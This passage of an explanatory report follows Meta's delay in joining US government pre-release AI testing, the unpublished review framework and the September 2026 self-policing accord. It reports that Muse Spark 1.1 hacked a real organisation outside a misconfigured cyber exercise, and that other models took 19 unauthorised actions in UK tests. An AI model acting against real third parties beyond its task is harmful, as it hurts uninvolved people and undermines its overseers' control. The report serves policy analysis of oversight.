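A year later, the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, which gave Meta a natural opportunity to defend the institute. Meta gave its submission to the newsletter Platformer, whose article *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that most of the submission argued for open models. Meta warned that export controls on such models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard, and it asked Trump to declare that training on copyrighted material was fair use.

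Platformer found that Meta's submission did not contain the word "safety". Meta therefore cannot have mentioned the US AI Safety Institute by its full name, though it could have discussed NIST or used an abbreviation. OpenAI and Google each used the word once. Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" the month before, and the companies appear to have adjusted their language to suit the new government.

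Meta's tone changed before the institute was renamed in June 2025, so the new name cannot have caused the shift. More likely, the change of administration led to both.

Meta was also represented by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that sent its own advice on 14 March 2025. The Forum said that NIST was well placed to improve the science of evaluations, and it supported voluntary testing by government experts before and after a model's release (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). This was the closest Meta came that year to a statement supporting the institute's testing work, but the Forum's position did not commit each member to act on it.

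In June 2026, TechRadar, citing New York Times reporting, described Meta as one of the few major developers that had not agreed to let the government review models before release. Several rivals had already agreed, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta had no announced testing agreement before Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name, and it still had none a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the government after the change.

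## Government testing before release and Meta's late entry

OpenAI and Anthropic kept up their testing agreements with the government under the Trump administration. These agreements go further than consortium membership because they give government evaluators access to a developer's models, including unreleased ones. By June 2026, five large American developers had signed such agreements, but Meta had not. Whether Meta has signed one since is unconfirmed, although it has agreed to two looser arrangements with the White House.

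### What the government gets from a testing agreement

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from 5 May 2026, is the clearest public account of the terms. The agreements let the institute, then called CAISI, evaluate a developer's models before and after release and do research with the developer.

Early access is probably the most valuable part. A developer that learns before release that its model can help with a cyberattack can add protections, delay the launch, or keep the weights private if it had planned to publish them.

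Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Testing these versions shows evaluators what an attacker could get by bypassing the refusals, which tests of the finished product alone may not reveal.

The agreements support testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part. Government specialists know things about weapons and hostile hackers that they cannot share with a company, so they can test for dangers that a developer would not know to look for.

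Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the joint work would include testing the company's frontier models, assessing safeguards and reducing risks to national security and public safety, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

NIST describes product improvements resulting from these tests as voluntary. As far as the announcement shows, a developer could get a worrying result and still release the model.

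### The companies that signed

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, a month after Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. Both later renegotiated their terms to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed too. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

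NIST did not break that figure down by company, so the figure does not show whether CAISI has ever tested a Meta model. CAISI could have tested Meta's open models without the company's help, as it did with Chinese ones. But without an agreement, the government gets an open model at the same time as everyone else, including anyone who wants to misuse it.

Meta's absence attracted little notice in May. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that "all five major frontier labs" now gave the government early access, a count that excluded Meta. Seven weeks later, the press was treating Meta as a sixth major developer and asking why it had not signed.

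### The June order and the pressure on Meta

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, described the order as an invitation to offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, a selected group with early access. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as covered, using benchmarks that officials could classify.

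The order was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Its text, quoted in Forlini's *‘Baffling’* (2026), ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Even without a legal duty to comply, Meta had good reason to take a request to cooperate seriously, because the government had other ways to apply pressure. Forlini reported that in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before allowing them back. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the July debut of GPT-5.6. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, said that OpenAI had to limit the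 first release of those models to trusted partners. It also cited Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who argued that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

The request became public on 23 June, when the New York Times reported that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models for security review. According to Stanciuc, the Times called Meta the only major US developer that had not agreed. Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails contained, so the account of the pressure relies on the newspaper's anonymous sources.

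Meta's reply makes it fairly certain that the company had not yet signed an agreement. Spokesperson Francis Brennan said that Meta shared the government's goal of American leadership in powerful and safe AI and was working through the details of an agreement, according to Herald Business. The headline of Hale (2026), "We hope to sign the agreement soon", gives the rest of the reply.

There is no known announcement that Meta signed an agreement, so the date and terms of any agreement are also unknown. NIST announced its agreements with the other five developers, so it would probably have announced one with Meta too, but the two sides could have signed quietly. It is also unconfirmed whether government evaluators had access to Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released in July, or Muse Wonder, which followed in October.

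### The framework that nobody published

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the review process. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the process.

Meta and other companies went to the White House on 4 August to review the framework. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. The reported agreement is the closest thing to a Meta commitment on government testing that summer, but it does not show that Meta signed an agreement with CAISI. Various administration officials, rather than one agency, were to run the reviews. Forlini also found it unclear whether the text was final, since attendees had discussed another event.

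Nolan's sources described a process for closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A developer could give the government a nearly finished version for up to 30 days before release. The government would hold it in a secure environment and log who used it, and the company's staff might have only limited access. One source said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

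Open-weight models appear to be exempt. Trump's advisers reportedly told companies at the meeting that the government would not include such models in the voluntary tests for the time being. If that is right, Meta could agree to the framework and still publish a new open model without offering it for review. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because only tests done before release can inform the decision to publish. It makes more sense commercially, since a 30-day wait could put American open models further behind their Chinese rivals.

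CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the testing framework it finalised in August (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check which of Meta's models it covered or what Meta had agreed to do with them.

### Meta's own testing and the Muse Spark incident

Meta was testing models before release without the government. When it introduced Muse Spark in April 2026, its scientists tested the model's safety under simulated operational pressure. UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) reports that they used PropensityBench, a framework developed by a team led from the University of Maryland. Using an outside benchmark makes it harder for a company to design a test that its model will pass, but Meta still decided which tests to run and what to do about the results.

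Meta also hired outside testers. On 5 August it disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during one of their cybersecurity exercises. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described what happened in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg two days later. The model was attempting a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the player hacks into a practice target. Meta's evaluation partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test so that the model could reach the internet. The model then exploited a security flaw at a real organisation that had no part in the exercise.

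According to Nolan, Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, since the faulty setup had left the connection open. That distinction is fair when judging how capable the model was, but it matters little to the organisation the model attacked.

Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democratic senator from Delaware, asked Meta to say by 7 September whether it had told any federal agency about the incident and, if so, which one and when. A yes would not establish whether any agency had tested the model, since a company can report an incident to an agency that has never seen the model.

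Government testers have had similar trouble. Nolan reported that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own evaluations that July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. Giving a government a model with fewer safeguards therefore creates a risk, and an agreement needs to specify who must contain the model and who is responsible if containment fails.

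### Possible reasons for the delay

Meta's only explanation has been that it was still working out the details. This has some support, because the agreements cover classified work, models with weakened safeguards and evaluators from several agencies, and a careful legal department could spend months on any of these. It is unclear which terms, if any, caused difficulty. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all settled their agreements by May, so other large companies evidently found the terms acceptable. Legal detail could easily account for the seven weeks between their announcement and the Times report, but it does not explain the whole period since August 2024 well unless Meta started negotiating late.

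Releasing open weights could have made Meta warier of government testing than its rivals were. Its 2024 filing to the government shows how much it wanted to keep open release free of early binding rules, and a bad test result could create pressure to keep a model closed. It is conjecture that this fear delayed Meta. 高 places Microsoft in the open-weights camp with Meta and Nvidia, yet Microsoft signed in May. The August framework's exemption for open models cannot explain the earlier delay either, though it may have made Meta more willing to agree to that framework.

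Distance from the frontier may have made an agreement with Meta less urgent in some earlier periods, but it does not explain the situation in June 2026 well. Meta had unveiled Muse Spark in April, and Herald Business reported that industry observers considered the model broadly competitive with the latest from Meta's main rivals. The government would also have had little reason to press for access to a model it considered unimportant. Press coverage gives some support to the idea that Meta was too far behind to matter, since Tom's Hardware did not count the company among the major frontier labs in May.

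The remaining explanation is that Meta was reluctant. It was the last of the six to agree, if it has agreed at all, and the matter became public only after repeated government requests. Meta had also belonged since 2024 to the Frontier Model Forum, which supported voluntary government testing, so it had no obvious objection in principle. Perhaps it accepted government testing in general but was less willing to hand over its own models. This explanation fits the long delay better than the others, but it is also conjecture, because no public document shows Meta's executives deciding to hold out.

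### The September accord

Meta was much quicker to support a White House accord that relied on companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which Duball calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Zuckerberg appears to have helped create the accord as well as signing it. Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) traced the idea to a conversation involving him. Citing press reports, Stan (2026) wrote in *‘This is a start’* that Zuckerberg pitched it at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft does have a government testing agreement, so its position is the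 reverse of Meta's.

The companies agreed to take four steps:

- Set up internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends.
- Give the staff who oversee models enough authority to stop them from hacking into other systems.
- Hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
- Create a committee of the board to review the reports of internal and external auditors.

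Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but Duball found that the signers had announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, according to the accord's text, it might make sense over time to turn the steps into laws and regulations. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and that more could follow.

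The companies set no dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. The White House published the deadlines that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Commitment | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | |
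| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Board review | | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee |

Some of these are easy to meet. Meta already has people who test models for safety, so it might only need to give a team a formal role. It can meet the second deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditor may also start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. For the board review, the companies promised only to aim for a meeting.

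### Company auditors and government testers

Even an excellent external audit under the accord would not replace a government test. The auditor mainly checks whether Meta's controls work, while a CAISI evaluation mainly tests what the model can do, such as whether it helps someone break into a power company's network. An auditor might confirm that Meta followed all its procedures and still miss a dangerous capability that those procedures were not designed to detect.

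Meta will choose its auditor and presumably pay for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to please Meta. Government evaluators do not depend on Meta for business, and they can use classified information and compare Meta's models with other companies' unreleased ones. But they are vulnerable to politics, because an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China may not welcome a finding that delays a launch.

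The results also go to different people. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of Meta's board. Zuckerberg chairs that board and is also chief executive, so the committee's independence matters a great deal. Under a testing agreement, officials learn about the model's capabilities directly and can warn other agencies, even if the public never sees the results.

Audits do have the advantage of covering parts of a company that a model test cannot. An auditor could have checked before August whether Meta had verified that Irregular's test environment was cut off from the internet. An evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1 alone could have shown that the model was good at hacking but would not have found the fault in Irregular's setup.
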